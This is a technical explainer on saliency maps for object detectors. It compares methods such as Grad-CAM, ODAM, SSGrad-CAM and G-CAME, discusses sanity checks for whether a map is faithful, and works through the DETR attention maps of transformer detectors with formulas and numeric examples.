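# Saliency maps for a single detection: using one detection's gradient, and testing whether the map reflects the model

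## What a detector outputs and what a saliency map claims about it

An object detector takes a picture and returns a list of the objects in it, each with a category label and a rectangle (the bounding box) around it. An image classifier returns labels for the picture as a whole. Modern detectors are deep neural networks, and people can't tell why a network produced a particular box by reading its learned weights. A saliency map is one attempt to explain this. It is a picture-sized grid of numbers, usually displayed as a heat map over the picture, that is supposed to show how much each region mattered for the model's output.

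Researchers developed most saliency methods for classifiers. *Explaining What Machines See* (Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad, 2025), a review of explanation methods for detectors, still describes the work on detectors as limited. Detectors pose an added difficulty because one image yields many outputs. In a street scene with six people and two cars, the pixels that mattered for one person's box may not have mattered for a car's box, and a single heat map for the scene cannot separate the two. One family of methods narrows the map to a single object using the gradient of that object's score or one of its box coordinates. A separate and harder question is whether the narrowed map is faithful, meaning that it shows what the model used and does not merely look sensible to people.

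### One image through a detector

The image first passes through the backbone, a large network that is convolutional in most detectors, meaning that each layer slides small filters over its input. Each channel of a layer produces a feature map, a grid of activations that is usually coarser than the image. The detection head, the last part of the detector, turns these feature maps into class scores and boxes.

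RetinaNet, which Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, is a convenient example because its head has a regular structure. The head works on feature maps at five resolutions, each with 256 channels. The finest grid has one position for every 8 pixels in each direction, and the coarsest has one for every 128. Each position has nine anchors, which are reference rectangles of different sizes and shapes. One small network outputs a score for every class and every anchor, and another outputs four numbers per anchor that shift and stretch it into a box. With 80 classes, that makes 720 class scores and 36 box numbers at each position. Lin and colleagues estimate that such a detector has to process about 100,000 candidate locations per image. RetinaNet is a one-stage detector, like the widely deployed YOLO detectors, which means it goes from feature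 maps to scored boxes without first selecting regions.

A two-stage detector makes that selection. The standard example, *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015), added a region proposal network that picks out rectangles likely to contain an object of some kind. A second stage then uses the features inside each rectangle to assign a class and correct the box. A picture of 1000 by 600 pixels gives a feature map of roughly 60 by 40 positions, with nine anchors at each, which makes about 20,000 candidates. Removing near-duplicates leaves about 2,000. When the system runs on new pictures, it passes at most 300 or so of these to the second stage.

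Near-duplicates are unavoidable in both designs, since many neighbouring anchors cover the same object. The usual remedy is non-maximum suppression (NMS). *ODAM* (Zhao and Chan, 2023) describes the classical procedure, which sorts the candidates by confidence, goes down the list, and discards any candidate whose box overlaps an already accepted box too much. Overlap is measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels, one shifted sideways by 10 pixels, share 9,000 pixels out of 11,000, an IoU of 0.82. With a threshold of 0.7, NMS discards the less confident one. The procedure assumes that strongly overlapping boxes show the same object, which fails in crowds, where one person stands half behind another.

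NMS selects among candidate boxes without changing their scores, so a surviving box keeps the score the head gave it. The gradient of that score therefore contains no information about why NMS kept that box over the others. For two-stage detectors, Ren and colleagues point out that one of their training schemes ignores the derivative with respect to the coordinates of the proposed boxes, although the network computes those coordinates too. A gradient map that ignores this derivative also misses any influence the image had on the score through those coordinates.

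Transformer detectors descend from DETR, which Carion, Massa and colleagues (2020) presented in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers*. DETR keeps a convolutional backbone, typically with 2,048 feature maps at one thirty-second of the image's resolution. A transformer encoder then mixes information between all positions by attention, an operation that replaces each vector with one containing a weighted blend of the others. A decoder follows, with a fixed number of object queries, vectors that each gather evidence for one possible object. Each query produces either one class and one box or the output "no object". During training, a matching algorithm pairs each labelled object with exactly one query, and the loss pushes the unmatched queries towards "no object". DETR therefore needs no NMS. *Rethinking Transformer-based Set Prediction for Object Detection* (2020) attributes this to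 the attention among the queries, which can learn to remove duplicates, and notes that different queries attend to different locations in the image.

Using NMS no longer reliably distinguishes convolutional detectors from others. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) report in *Ultralytics YOLO26* that most convolutional detectors still depend on it, but that YOLOv10 and their own YOLO26 do not, because they train a branch of the head to give a single prediction per object.

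### One number to explain, and its gradient

A detection is a set of numbers in any architecture. In *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020) write it as a vector containing four coordinates for the corners of the box, a probability that the box contains an object (some detectors omit this), and a probability for each class. With 80 classes, the vector has 85 numbers. Petsiuk and colleagues note that saliency methods built for classifiers can explain only one number at a time. Whoever makes the map must therefore choose one, called the target, such as the "person" score of one detection or the horizontal position of the left side of its box.

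The choice of output changes what the map means. Zhao and Chan compute separate maps for the class score and for each of the four box coordinates. Many of their experiments use FCOS, a one-stage detector without anchors. In FCOS, each box number is the distance from a central point to one side of the box, so a larger number means a larger box. Their maps keep only positive influence, so a map for the left side highlights regions that push that side outwards. A region that holds the side in place would not show up.

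Many saliency methods start from the gradient of the target, that is, from how fast the target changes when a pixel or an activation changes slightly. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, illustrate it with the simplest possible model, a linear function of two inputs:

$$f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$$

The gradient is the pair $(w_1, w_2)$. Suppose the weights are 3 and −0.5. Raising $x_1$ by 0.1 raises the target by 0.3, and raising $x_2$ by 0.1 lowers it by 0.05. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ were the pixels of a two-pixel image, the saliency map would be (3, −0.5), and $x_1$ would look six times as important as $x_2$.

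Now let the actual input be $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 10$. The two terms of the sum are 3 and −5, so by this measure $x_2$ matters more. The gradient measures how sensitive the output is to each input, while the product of gradient and input measures each input's share of the total. Both kinds of map are called saliency maps, so a reader who doesn't know which one is shown can easily draw the wrong conclusion.

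A detector is not linear, so its gradient differs from picture to picture and describes only the effect of small changes to the picture at hand. The gradient can be taken with respect to the pixels, which gives a fine-grained and typically noisy map, or with respect to the feature maps, which gives a coarse map that software then enlarges to the size of the picture. With a backbone like DETR's, a picture of 640 by 480 pixels shrinks to a grid of 20 by 15, so 300 values represent 307,200 pixels. Much of the smoothness of the blobs in published heat maps comes from this enlargement.

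### Image-wide, class-specific and object-specific maps

Suppose a detector finds two people and a dog in a photograph. An image-wide map is a single grid for the whole photograph and doesn't show which detection a bright region belongs to. A class-specific map for "person" concerns the category, so it highlights both people. An object-specific map (also called "instance-specific") concerns one detection, such as the person on the left.

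Choosing one detection's score as the target is not enough to get an object-specific map. Petsiuk and colleagues tried this with the detector YOLOv3 and Grad-CAM, a classifier method, and the maps highlighted all objects of similar categories. The target was the score for one detected person, but Grad-CAM reduces the gradient over each feature map to one weight, which discards the positions where the gradient was large. ODAM, Zhao and Chan's method, keeps those positions.

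Some papers on detectors call an image-wide map a "global explanation". In most other writing on explaining models, a global explanation covers the behaviour of the whole model over many inputs, and a local one covers a single input. An image-wide map is local in this sense because it concerns one photograph, so calling it "image-wide" avoids confusion. Petsiuk and colleagues follow the common usage. They call their single maps local explanations, and they average the maps of all detections in a category to get a more general picture. Their average map for sinks was bright above the sink, where the tap usually is.

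### Which object, and on what evidence

A map of an object's location can be useful even when the detector has already drawn a box around it, because in a crowd the boxes of two pedestrians can overlap so much that it is unclear which of them a given box belongs to. Zhao and Chan use the term object discrimination for the task of using the map to show which object the model detected. They distinguish it from object specification, the older task of showing which features were important for the predicted class.

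A map can identify the detected object well but misrepresent the evidence the detector used, or the reverse. Petsiuk and colleagues found detections of skis that depended on the ski poles and detections of sinks that depended on the tap, both outside the box. Other detections depended on a small part of the object, such as the logo on a laptop. If a detector relied on the poles to detect skis, a map that exactly fills the outline of the skis identifies the object but is wrong about the evidence. A map centred on the poles would be right about the evidence, but most people would take it for a poorly localised map of the skis.

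Published comparisons often score a saliency map by checking it against a human-drawn outline of the object. As Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledge, this assumes that the model uses only the object and not its surroundings. A high score is decent evidence that the map picks out the right object, but weak evidence about what the detector used. That evidence is weakest for detectors that rely on context or on some accidental cue in the training pictures, which are the ones a developer would most want to catch.

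### What a sanity check can settle

People are poor at judging by eye whether a saliency map is faithful to the model. Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps for an image classifier with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no trained model or training data, so it cannot explain any model's prediction, yet its output looked strikingly like that of some saliency methods. Viewers already know what the object is, and its highlighted outline seems to confirm that the model recognized it. Adebayo and colleagues describe this as a risk of confirmation bias.

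The risk is, if anything, larger with object detectors. Someone could run an edge detector over an image, erase everything outside a predicted box, and present the rest as an object-specific map. The map would cover the right object, trace its shape, and change with the chosen detection. Yet it would use only the box from the object detector, and the box was already known.

This is why researchers are interested in sanity checks, tests that a faithful map must pass but an unfaithful one may also pass. Adebayo and colleagues proposed two, which compare a trained model's maps with those from a model with random weights or from one trained on shuffled labels. Both test for invariance, meaning that the map stays the same when the model or the data changes. If replacing everything the model has learned barely changes the map, the map cannot help with any task that depends on what the model has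 learned, such as finding out why it makes a certain mistake. One can then reject the method for that task, though it might still be useful for studying the architecture alone, which is the same before and after.

Passing supports much less, as the linear function shows. Suppose a faulty method returned $(w_2, w_1)$ instead of $(w_1, w_2)$. Its output would change whenever the weights changed, so it would pass a test with random weights even though it assigned each input the other's influence. Sensitivity to the model is therefore necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. Adebayo and colleagues claim no more than this; they hoped their paper would be a step towards stricter evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

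A saliency method that passes or fails a sanity check on one detector won't necessarily do the same on another. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) reports that, with the same gradient-based methods, maps for the older detector SSD were insensitive to randomised weights, while maps for the newer EfficientDet-D0 passed the check.

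## Narrowing an image-wide map to one object in convolutional detectors

An object-specific map requires both a target that belongs to one detection and a rule for turning the target's gradient into a picture that preserves where the gradient was large. Most methods for convolutional detectors work on the feature maps of one layer and differ mainly in this rule. In the formulas, $A^k_{ij}$ is the activation at row $i$ and column $j$ of feature map $k$, $y$ is the target, and $Z$ is the number of positions in each feature map.

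### Maps that do not single out an object

Eigen-CAM uses no target. Bany Muhammad and Yeasin (2020), in *Eigen-CAM*, take the activations of the last convolutional layer and look for the mix of channels that accounts for as much of them as possible. If the matrix $O$ has one row per position and one column per channel, singular value decomposition, a standard way of factorising a matrix, finds this mix:

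$$O = U\Sigma V^{T}, \qquad L_{\text{Eigen-CAM}} = O\,v_1$$

Bany Muhammad and Yeasin call $v_1$, the first column of $V$, the first principal component. It holds one weight per channel, and the map at each position is the sum of the channels multiplied by these weights.

Eigen-CAM uses no class score or gradient, so every detection in a picture gets the same map. Bany Muhammad and Yeasin consider this an advantage, because a wrong classification cannot spoil the map. When they added noise too faint for people to notice, the image classifier VGG-16 changed its label, but the Eigen-CAM map stayed almost identical. This stability is useful for finding objects, but a map that barely changes when the label does fails as an explanation of the label. Their paper also shows maps from the second principal component, which highlight other things in the picture, but the method does not link components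 to particular detections.

Grad-CAM does use a target. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed it for networks that classify or caption whole images. It averages the gradient over each feature map to get one weight per channel, and then adds up the weighted feature maps:

$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L_{\text{Grad-CAM}}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

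ReLU sets negative values to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues use it to keep only the features that raise the score, since they expect negative regions to belong to other categories. Without it, their maps sometimes highlighted more than the desired class.

The averaging comes from an older method, class activation mapping (CAM), for classifiers that average each feature map and compute the class score as a weighted sum of the averages. In such a network, the gradient is the same at every position of a feature map, so averaging it loses no information. But a detection's score depends mostly on features near one place, so its gradient is large there and small or zero elsewhere, and averaging it discards that location.

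Suppose, for example, that a layer has a single feature map with four cells in a row and activations (2, 0, 2, 0). One object lies in cell 1 and another in cell 3, and the first detection's score is 3 times the activation of cell 1. The gradient is (3, 0, 0, 0) and its average is 0.75, so Grad-CAM gives (1.5, 0, 1.5, 0). The map highlights both objects equally, although changing cell 3 would not affect the first detection's score. If the second detection's score is 3 times the activation of cell 3, its Grad-CAM map is the same. Eigen-CAM gives (2, 0, 2, 0) for both detections.

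One-stage detectors come close to this situation because their heads apply the same filters at every position. The gradients of two people's scores are roughly shifted copies of each other, with nearly the same average. Kirchknopf, Slijepčević and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining YOLO*, ran into the problem with a small YOLO detector for street scenes. They traced a surviving box back through non-maximum suppression to the output neurons that produced it, and applied Grad-CAM to those neurons. The map for one detected person's class score also highlighted other people. The map for objectness, the score for there being any object in the box, highlighted every place where the network found a possible object.

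### ODAM: a weight for every position

Zhao and Chan start from the assumption that a detection's output is a weighted sum of the activations, with a separate weight for every position in every channel. ODAM estimates these weights from the gradient:

$$w^k=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k}\right), \qquad H=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w^k\circ A^k\Big)$$

Backpropagation applies the chain rule backwards from the output to compute the gradient of the chosen number at every position of every feature map. The operation $\Phi$ blurs each gradient grid with a Gaussian filter because raw gradients are noisy. The filter's width varies with the size of the predicted object on the feature map. ODAM then multiplies each blurred gradient by the activation at the same position ($\circ$ denotes this element-wise product), sums the products over the channels, and sets negative totals to zero.

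Without the blurring, the four-cell example gives (3, 0, 0, 0) times (2, 0, 2, 0), which is (6, 0, 0, 0), so the second object disappears from the map. The map adds up to 6, which is the score, so the assumption of a weighted sum holds exactly here. Real detectors are not linear, so the products need not add up to the score.

Blurring the gradient brings back some of the leakage. A filter with the weights 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 turns the gradient into (1.2, 0.6, 0.3, 0) and the map into (2.4, 0, 0.6, 0). A filter that averaged over the whole grid would turn ODAM into Grad-CAM. The width of the filter is therefore a compromise between noise and leakage. Zhao and Chan found that in crowds, the maps of some people spread onto their neighbours. The filter could cause this spread, or the detector could be using the neighbour's features, and a reader can't tell which from the finished map.

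ODAM's calculation takes about 2 milliseconds per detection, while D-RISE, the masking method of Petsiuk and colleagues, took about 3 minutes per image with 5,000 masks on the same detector.

### Maps for the sides of the box

In Zhao and Chan's examples, the class score usually depends on the middle of the object, while the box coordinates depend on its outermost parts. Maps for individual coordinates can therefore help diagnose a badly placed box. When the right side of a surfboard's box was misplaced, the map for that side highlighted a person's leg in one picture and the horizon in another. The class-score map would not have revealed either, since the detector had the class right.

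The standard map for an FCOS box keeps only the features that push a side of the box outwards. Reversing the gradient shows the features that pull the side inwards, which tend to lie further inside the object. Two other versions show both signs in different colours or take absolute values. Zhao and Chan asked 10 people to rank the four versions as explanations of a given side. The standard version ranked best, with an average rank of 2.06, compared with 3.01 for the reversed gradient. This ranking reflects what people find helpful and doesn't establish which version best accounts for the prediction.

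For an overview of a whole detection, Zhao and Chan take the largest of the five values at each position:

$$H_{\text{comb}}=\max\left(H_{\text{class}},H_{x_1},H_{y_1},H_{x_2},H_{y_2}\right)$$

The combined map shows that a region affected at least one output, but not which one. It also mixes units, since one map is for a class score and the other four are for distances. Unless the five maps are on a common scale before they are combined, the output with the largest gradients can dominate.

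### Other ways of restoring location

SSGrad-CAM keeps Grad-CAM's channel weights and multiplies each weighted feature map by a "space map" $S^k$. Yamauchi, in *Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM++*, gives the formulas:

$$S^k=\frac{\left|\partial y/\partial A^k\right|}{\max\left|\partial y/\partial A^k\right|}, \qquad L=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k (\alpha_k A^k)\circ S^k\Big)$$

The space map has values from 0 to 1 and marks where the gradient is large. In the four-cell example, the space map is (1, 0, 0, 0) and SSGrad-CAM gives (1.5, 0, 0, 0), which is as well localised as ODAM's result.

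The two methods give different maps when the gradient has both signs. Suppose the first detection's score is 3 times cell 1 minus cell 3, so that features on the second object lower it. The gradient is (3, 0, −1, 0), which averages 0.5. ODAM's products are (6, 0, −2, 0), and the ReLU sets the negative one to zero. SSGrad-CAM gives (1, 0, 0.33, 0), because taking the gradient's absolute value makes evidence against the detection count in its favor. If the gradient were (3, 0, −3, 0), the average would be zero and SSGrad-CAM would return an empty map.

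Yamauchi addresses another weakness of the average, namely that a feature covering few positions gets a small weight however much it matters. On a teddy bear, SSGrad-CAM highlighted only small regions near the nose, while his improved version also highlighted the eyes and ears. SSGrad-CAM++ keeps the space map but replaces the average with a weighted sum of the positive gradients, adapted from a classifier method called Grad-CAM++:

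$$w_k=\sum_{i,j}a^k_{ij}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right)$$

$$a^k_{ij}=\frac{\dfrac{\partial^2 y}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^2}}{2\,\dfrac{\partial^2 y}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^2}\,M_{ij}+\sum_{p,q}A^k_{pq}M_{pq}\,\dfrac{\partial^3 y}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^3}}$$

$M$ is a grid of ones and zeros that marks the region from which the detector computed the score, which in Faster R-CNN is the proposed rectangle. The coefficients need a nonlinear target, because with a linear one, as in the four-cell example, all the higher derivatives are zero and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. In Yamauchi's comparison on Faster R-CNN, SSGrad-CAM++ did better than ODAM on most measures, although ODAM kept slightly more of the map's total brightness inside the object's outline. The space map still contains absolute values, so the problem with negative gradients remains.

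G-CAME restores location with a mask instead. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *G-CAME*, use the gradient to find the cell that produced the detection, and multiply Grad-CAM's weighted feature maps by a Gaussian bump $G_\sigma$ centred on that cell:

$$L=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{k:\,\alpha_k>0}G_\sigma\circ\alpha_kA^k-\sum_{k:\,\alpha_k<0}G_\sigma\circ\alpha_kA^k\Big)$$

The minus sign is odd because when $\alpha_k$ is negative, subtracting $\alpha_kA^k$ adds a positive amount, so channels that lower the score brighten the map just as channels that raise it do. Nguyen and colleagues say that the negative part reduces the score and that they subtract it to get a smoother map. If they mean the absolute value of the negative part, the formula is Grad-CAM with a mask applied.

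The width of the bump depends on the average gradient and on the ratio between the size of the image, $H$ by $W$, and that of the feature map, $h$ by $w$:

$$\sigma=\log\left|\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right|\cdot\log\sqrt{\frac{HW}{hw}}\cdot\frac{3}{\left\lfloor(\sqrt{hw}-1)/2\right\rfloor}$$

The rule for $\sigma$ does not use the size of the predicted box. With natural logarithms, an image of 640 by 640 pixels and an average gradient of 0.001, $\sigma$ has a magnitude of about 1 cell (roughly 9 pixels) on an 80 by 80 grid and about 8 cells (roughly 255 pixels) on a 20 by 20 grid. Detectors tend to find larger objects on coarser grids, so the rule will often be about right, but two objects of different sizes on the same grid can get the same mask.

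The more serious objection to G-CAME concerns faithfulness, because a map concentrated on the detected object is hardly evidence that the detector used that object. The formula produces this concentration by multiplying the map by a mask that is almost zero far from the chosen cell. If the detector relied on ski poles to detect skis, the mask would dim the poles however much they contributed.

Fahim and colleagues worked on classifiers, where the trouble was a map for "cat" that also showed traces of a dog. Fahim, Saqib and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Gradient Weight's Influence over Saliency Map Estimation*, first form a "global guidance map" $G$ and then use it to filter the feature maps before Grad-CAM's weighted sum:

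$$G=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k}\circ A^k\Big), \qquad L=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k\,(G\circ A^k)\Big)$$

The guidance map uses ODAM's formula without the blurring. Because it is the same for every channel and never negative, it can move outside the sum, and the final map is the guidance map multiplied by the Grad-CAM map. A region is therefore bright in the final map only if it is bright in both. The target in Fahim and colleagues' work is the class score for the whole image, although they call their maps instance-specific. If two sheep both raise the "sheep" score, both stay bright. Keeping the gradient's position isolates an object only if the target belongs to that object.

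The table applies the formulas to both versions of the four-cell example. ODAM is computed without blurring, and G-CAME uses a mask with a standard deviation of one cell.

| Method | Target: 3 × cell 1 | Target: 3 × cell 1 − cell 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Eigen-CAM | (2, 0, 2, 0) | (2, 0, 2, 0) |
| Grad-CAM | (1.5, 0, 1.5, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) |
| ODAM | (6, 0, 0, 0) | (6, 0, 0, 0) |
| SSGrad-CAM | (1.5, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0.33, 0) |
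| G-CAME | (1.5, 0, 0.20, 0) | (1, 0, 0.14, 0) |
| Guidance map times Grad-CAM | (9, 0, 0, 0) | (6, 0, 0, 0) |

### Subtracting the neighbours' maps

Even a map without leakage can light up a region that mattered for several detections. To find what distinguishes one object from the others, Xia, Zhao and Chan, in *Explaining Object Detection Through Difference Map*, subtract the other objects' maps from it. They compute ODAM's combined map for every detected object, leave out the blurring, and rescale each map to run from 0 to 1. The difference map for object $i$ is

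$$\Delta_i=H_i-\max_{n\neq i}H_n$$

Positive values mark regions that matter more for this object than for any other, and a ReLU can remove the rest.

Suppose two detections both depend on a region between them, with maps (1, 0.8, 0, 0) and (0, 0.8, 1, 0). The first detection's difference map, (1, 0, −1, 0), is zero in the shared region even though the detector used that region for both objects. The original map is therefore the better guide to what the first detection depended on. In a picture of a rider on a horse, Xia and colleagues found that Faster R-CNN's difference map was neutral on the rider's legs, which suggests that the legs counted equally for the person and the horse. FCOS's difference map assigned the legs to the person.

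Xia and colleagues tested the maps on FCOS by replacing pixels with random values, starting with the brightest in the map, and tracking the class scores. On a scale where 100 means that a score never dropped, the other objects in the picture scored 99.0 with the difference map and 96.1 with ODAM, while the target scored about the same with both (60.7 and 61.3). The difference map therefore found regions that were more exclusive to the target. But when they restored pixels to an empty image in the same order, the target's score recovered a little less with the difference map (44.3) than with ODAM (46.1).

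The result depends on which other detections are included. If a duplicate box for the same object remains, its map will be almost the same as the target's, so the subtraction will leave almost nothing. Rescaling every map to the same range also gives a low-confidence detection as much weight as a high-confidence one.

### Gradients taken back to the pixels

Backpropagation can continue past the feature maps to the image. Gwon and Howell (2023), in *ODSmoothGrad*, do this for the class and the four box coordinates of each detection in RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN. Their method builds on a classifier technique that keeps the largest absolute gradient among the colour channels at each pixel. Since a single map is noisy, they average the maps from 20 copies of the image, each with random noise added. The detector may return its boxes in a different order for each copy, so they match boxes between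 runs by requiring an IoU of at least 0.7.

This method does not average the gradient over positions, so it keeps the gradient's location without a special rule. Unlike ODAM's products of gradient and activation, the resulting map measures sensitivity, and it mixes effects that raise the output with effects that lower it.

*DExT* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2022), a toolkit with a similar aim, applies four pixel-level methods to SSD512, Faster R-CNN and EfficientDet-D0. Two of them are guided backpropagation, which blocks negative gradients on their way back through the network, and integrated gradients, which accumulates gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. The other two add noise averaging to these. For the box, *DExT* first converts the head's offsets into positions in the image. A larger horizontal position moves the left side to the right, into the object,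 whereas a larger number in FCOS moves it to the left. The same sign in two maps labelled "left side" can therefore indicate opposite influences.

Pixel-level maps can reveal details that a coarse grid would hide. When EfficientDet-D0 mistook a dog for a cat, the guided backpropagation map showed what looked like a long tail, and Padmanabhan and colleagues suggest that this apparent tail led to the mistake. They also found patterns that seem to come from the network's architecture. Maps for Faster R-CNN had a sharp checkerboard texture. For SSD detectors trained to find marine debris, the choice of backbone affected both the texture of the maps and the regions they highlighted.

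Guided backpropagation also calls for caution because Selvaraju and colleagues had earlier found that, for a classifier, its maps for a cat and a dog in the same picture were nearly identical. The maps of separate detections differ more, but part of the difference is automatic, because a detection's output responds only to pixels within its field of view. Kirchknopf and colleagues prefer feature maps because, in their view, single pixels lack meaning, while the last layers represent recognisable features.

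### Which layer, and which form of the score

Selvaraju and colleagues recommend computing the map from a classifier's last convolutional layers because these combine abstract features with some spatial detail. Detectors offer more layers to choose from. Many have a feature pyramid network between the backbone and the head, which combines layers of different resolution. Zhao and Chan found that maps from this network's output, or from the features inside Faster R-CNN's proposed rectangles, were smoother and more concentrated than maps from the backbone.

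Part of this concentration follows from the architecture. In RetinaNet's head, five layers of 3 by 3 filters lie between the pyramid's output and a class score, so a score can respond to a block of at most 11 by 11 cells around its position, or 88 by 88 pixels on the finest grid. Outside this block the gradient is exactly zero, even in an untrained network. At the layer that Nguyen and colleagues use in the one-stage detector YOLOX, the block shrinks to one cell. In Faster R-CNN, the class score comes from features inside the proposed rectangle, so positions well outside it get no gradient from that score through the second stage.

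The detector may still have used the rest of the picture, because each cell of a late feature map depends on a much larger area of the image through the layers of the backbone. Even if ski poles influenced the features inside the box for the skis, a map at this level can only be bright inside the box. Enlarging the heat map then makes it look as if the pixels directly under the bright cells were responsible.

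A further choice is whether to explain the class score before or after the function that turns it into a probability. Selvaraju and colleagues and Padmanabhan and colleagues use the raw score. For a detector with a sigmoid, which maps each raw score $z$ to a probability $s$ between 0 and 1, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial A^k_{ij}}=s(1-s)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

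Including the sigmoid multiplies the gradient at every position by the same factor, so a single Grad-CAM or ODAM map looks the same with or without it once rescaled to a fixed range of colours. Before rescaling, the map's strength does change. The factor is 0.24 for a probability of 0.6 and about 0.01 for a probability of 0.99, so a very confident detection can have a faint map. In ODAM's combined map, the maximum can then come from the box coordinates instead of the class score. In G-CAME, the factor changes the average gradient and therefore the width of the mask.

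The softmax function, which makes the probabilities of all classes add up to 1, can also change the shape of the map. If $p_c$ is the probability of class $c$ and $z_c$ its raw score, then

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}=p_c\left(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}-\sum_m p_m\frac{\partial z_m}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right)$$

A feature that lowers the score for "cat" can raise the probability of "dog" without affecting the raw score for "dog". It would appear in a map of the probability but not in a map of the raw score. Neither map is wrong, since they show what affects two different numbers.

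The way maps are rescaled affects how they compare. When Kirchknopf and colleagues rescaled each map separately, the map for a false truck detection, apparently caused by white text on a red poster, looked as strong as the map for a correct one. Rescaling all maps in the dataset together made the false detection's map much fainter, which they took to mean that the detector was unsure. A faint map is weak evidence of that, because its brightness depends on the gradients and activations and not directly on the probability, which the detector already reports.

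### Training a detector to give separate maps

The methods so far leave the detector as it is. Odam-Train changes the detector so that its ODAM maps overlap less. For each labelled object, Zhao and Chan take the prediction whose box fits best and compare its map, $H_{\text{best}}$, with the maps of other predictions. They add two penalties to the usual training loss:

$$L_{\text{con}}=\sum-\log\cos(H_{\text{best}},H_{\text{same}}), \qquad L_{\text{sep}}=\sum-\log\big(1-\cos(H_{\text{best}},H_{\text{other}})\big)$$

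The cosine measures how similar two maps are, from 0 for maps that share no bright position to 1 for maps with the same pattern. The consistency loss $L_{\text{con}}$ makes the maps of predictions for the same object more similar, and the separation loss $L_{\text{sep}}$ makes the maps of different objects less similar. For two neighbouring people, the separation loss is 2.3 if their maps have a cosine of 0.9 and 0.11 if the cosine is 0.1.

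On CrowdHuman, a dataset of crowded scenes, Zhao and Chan measured the share of brightness inside people's boxes that fell in the wrong people's boxes. Odam-Train reduced this share from 56.9% to 51.3% and hardly changed detection accuracy. On the everyday pictures in the COCO dataset, however, the maps did slightly worse in tests that remove or restore pixels. Zhao and Chan see a trade-off, since a map that separates objects well leaves out context.

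Odam-Train produces a new detector, so it cannot help explain one that is already in use. Because its penalties act on the maps themselves, a detector could satisfy them either by relying less on neighbouring objects or by rearranging its features and gradients so that the maps look more separate while its predictions depend on much the same pixels. The pixel-removal tests provide no evidence that the maps became more faithful.

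The separated maps are useful for removing duplicate detections. Odam-NMS, Zhao and Chan's variant of non-maximum suppression, compares maps as well as boxes. It keeps two strongly overlapping boxes if the correlation between their maps is at most 0.2, and discards the less confident of two weakly overlapping boxes if the correlation is above 0.8. With Odam-Train and this rule, FCOS found 75.1% of the heavily overlapped people in CrowdHuman, up from 61.6% with ordinary training and suppression, but processing an image took 0.178 seconds instead of 0.114. The maps evidently contain information about which person a box belongs to, but they could help remove duplicates without showing why the detector recognised that person.

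## Narrowing attention maps to one object in transformer detectors

DETR and its successors have a backbone with feature maps, so ODAM and Grad-CAM work on them too. Unlike convolutional detectors, they also have a decoder that computes attention weights, which set how much each object query takes from each position in the image. One query's weights form a map for one object with no extra computation. Researchers disagree about whether this map needs correcting with a gradient before it can explain the detection.

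### How an object query reads the image

DETR's decoder has six layers and takes its image information from the encoder's grid of vectors, which has 20 by 15 positions in the earlier example. In each layer the object queries, 100 in the standard model, first exchange information among themselves by self-attention and then collect information from the image by cross-attention. For cross-attention, the layer computes a query vector from each object query, and a key vector and a value vector from each image position:

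$$A=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt d}\right), \qquad O=AV$$

$Q$ has one row per object query, $K$ and $V$ have one row per image position, and $d$ is the length of a query vector. The softmax makes the weights in each row of the attention matrix $A$ positive and makes them sum to 1. Row $j$ of $O$, the information that query $j$ receives, is therefore an average of the value vectors, weighted by row $j$ of $A$. Arranging the 300 weights in that row of $A$ on the 20 by 15 image grid gives the query's attention map. Each layer has eight "heads" that do this in parallel with different learned parameters, so getting a single map requires merging theirs, usually by averaging.

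The row corresponds to one object because the network that predicts a query's class and box uses only that query's final vector. Two people in a picture are detected by two different queries, each with its own row. When Carion and colleagues plotted these rows, most of the weight fell on the extremities of objects, such as heads and legs. They suspect that the encoder has already separated the objects, so the decoder needs only the extremities to find the class and boundaries.

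The cross-attention matrix is also the last place in a decoder layer where image positions appear. In DETR, everything after it has one row per object query, so it no longer has the layout of an image. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about models in which words attend to an image, where everything after the cross-attention has one row per word.

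### Why a large weight can mislead

An attention weight measures how much of a value vector went into the average, but not how that vector affected the score. A query classified as "dog" may place 40% of its attention on a location whose value vector lowers the "dog" score. The query's scores for "dog" and "cat" and its four box numbers also all come from the same vector, so the raw attention map is the same whichever output one wants to explain.

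Position can raise a weight too. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional DETR for Fast Training Convergence*, write out the product that determines DETR's weights. Query and key each have a content part $c$ and a position part $p$:

$$(c_q+p_q)^{T}(c_k+p_k)=c_q^{T}c_k+c_q^{T}p_k+p_q^{T}c_k+p_q^{T}p_k$$

The last term does not depend on what the picture shows. A position can get a large weight partly because it lies where this query tends to attend, and Carion and colleagues found that each query specialises in certain areas and box sizes. The value vector carries only content, so a large weight does not guarantee that the position supplied anything useful.

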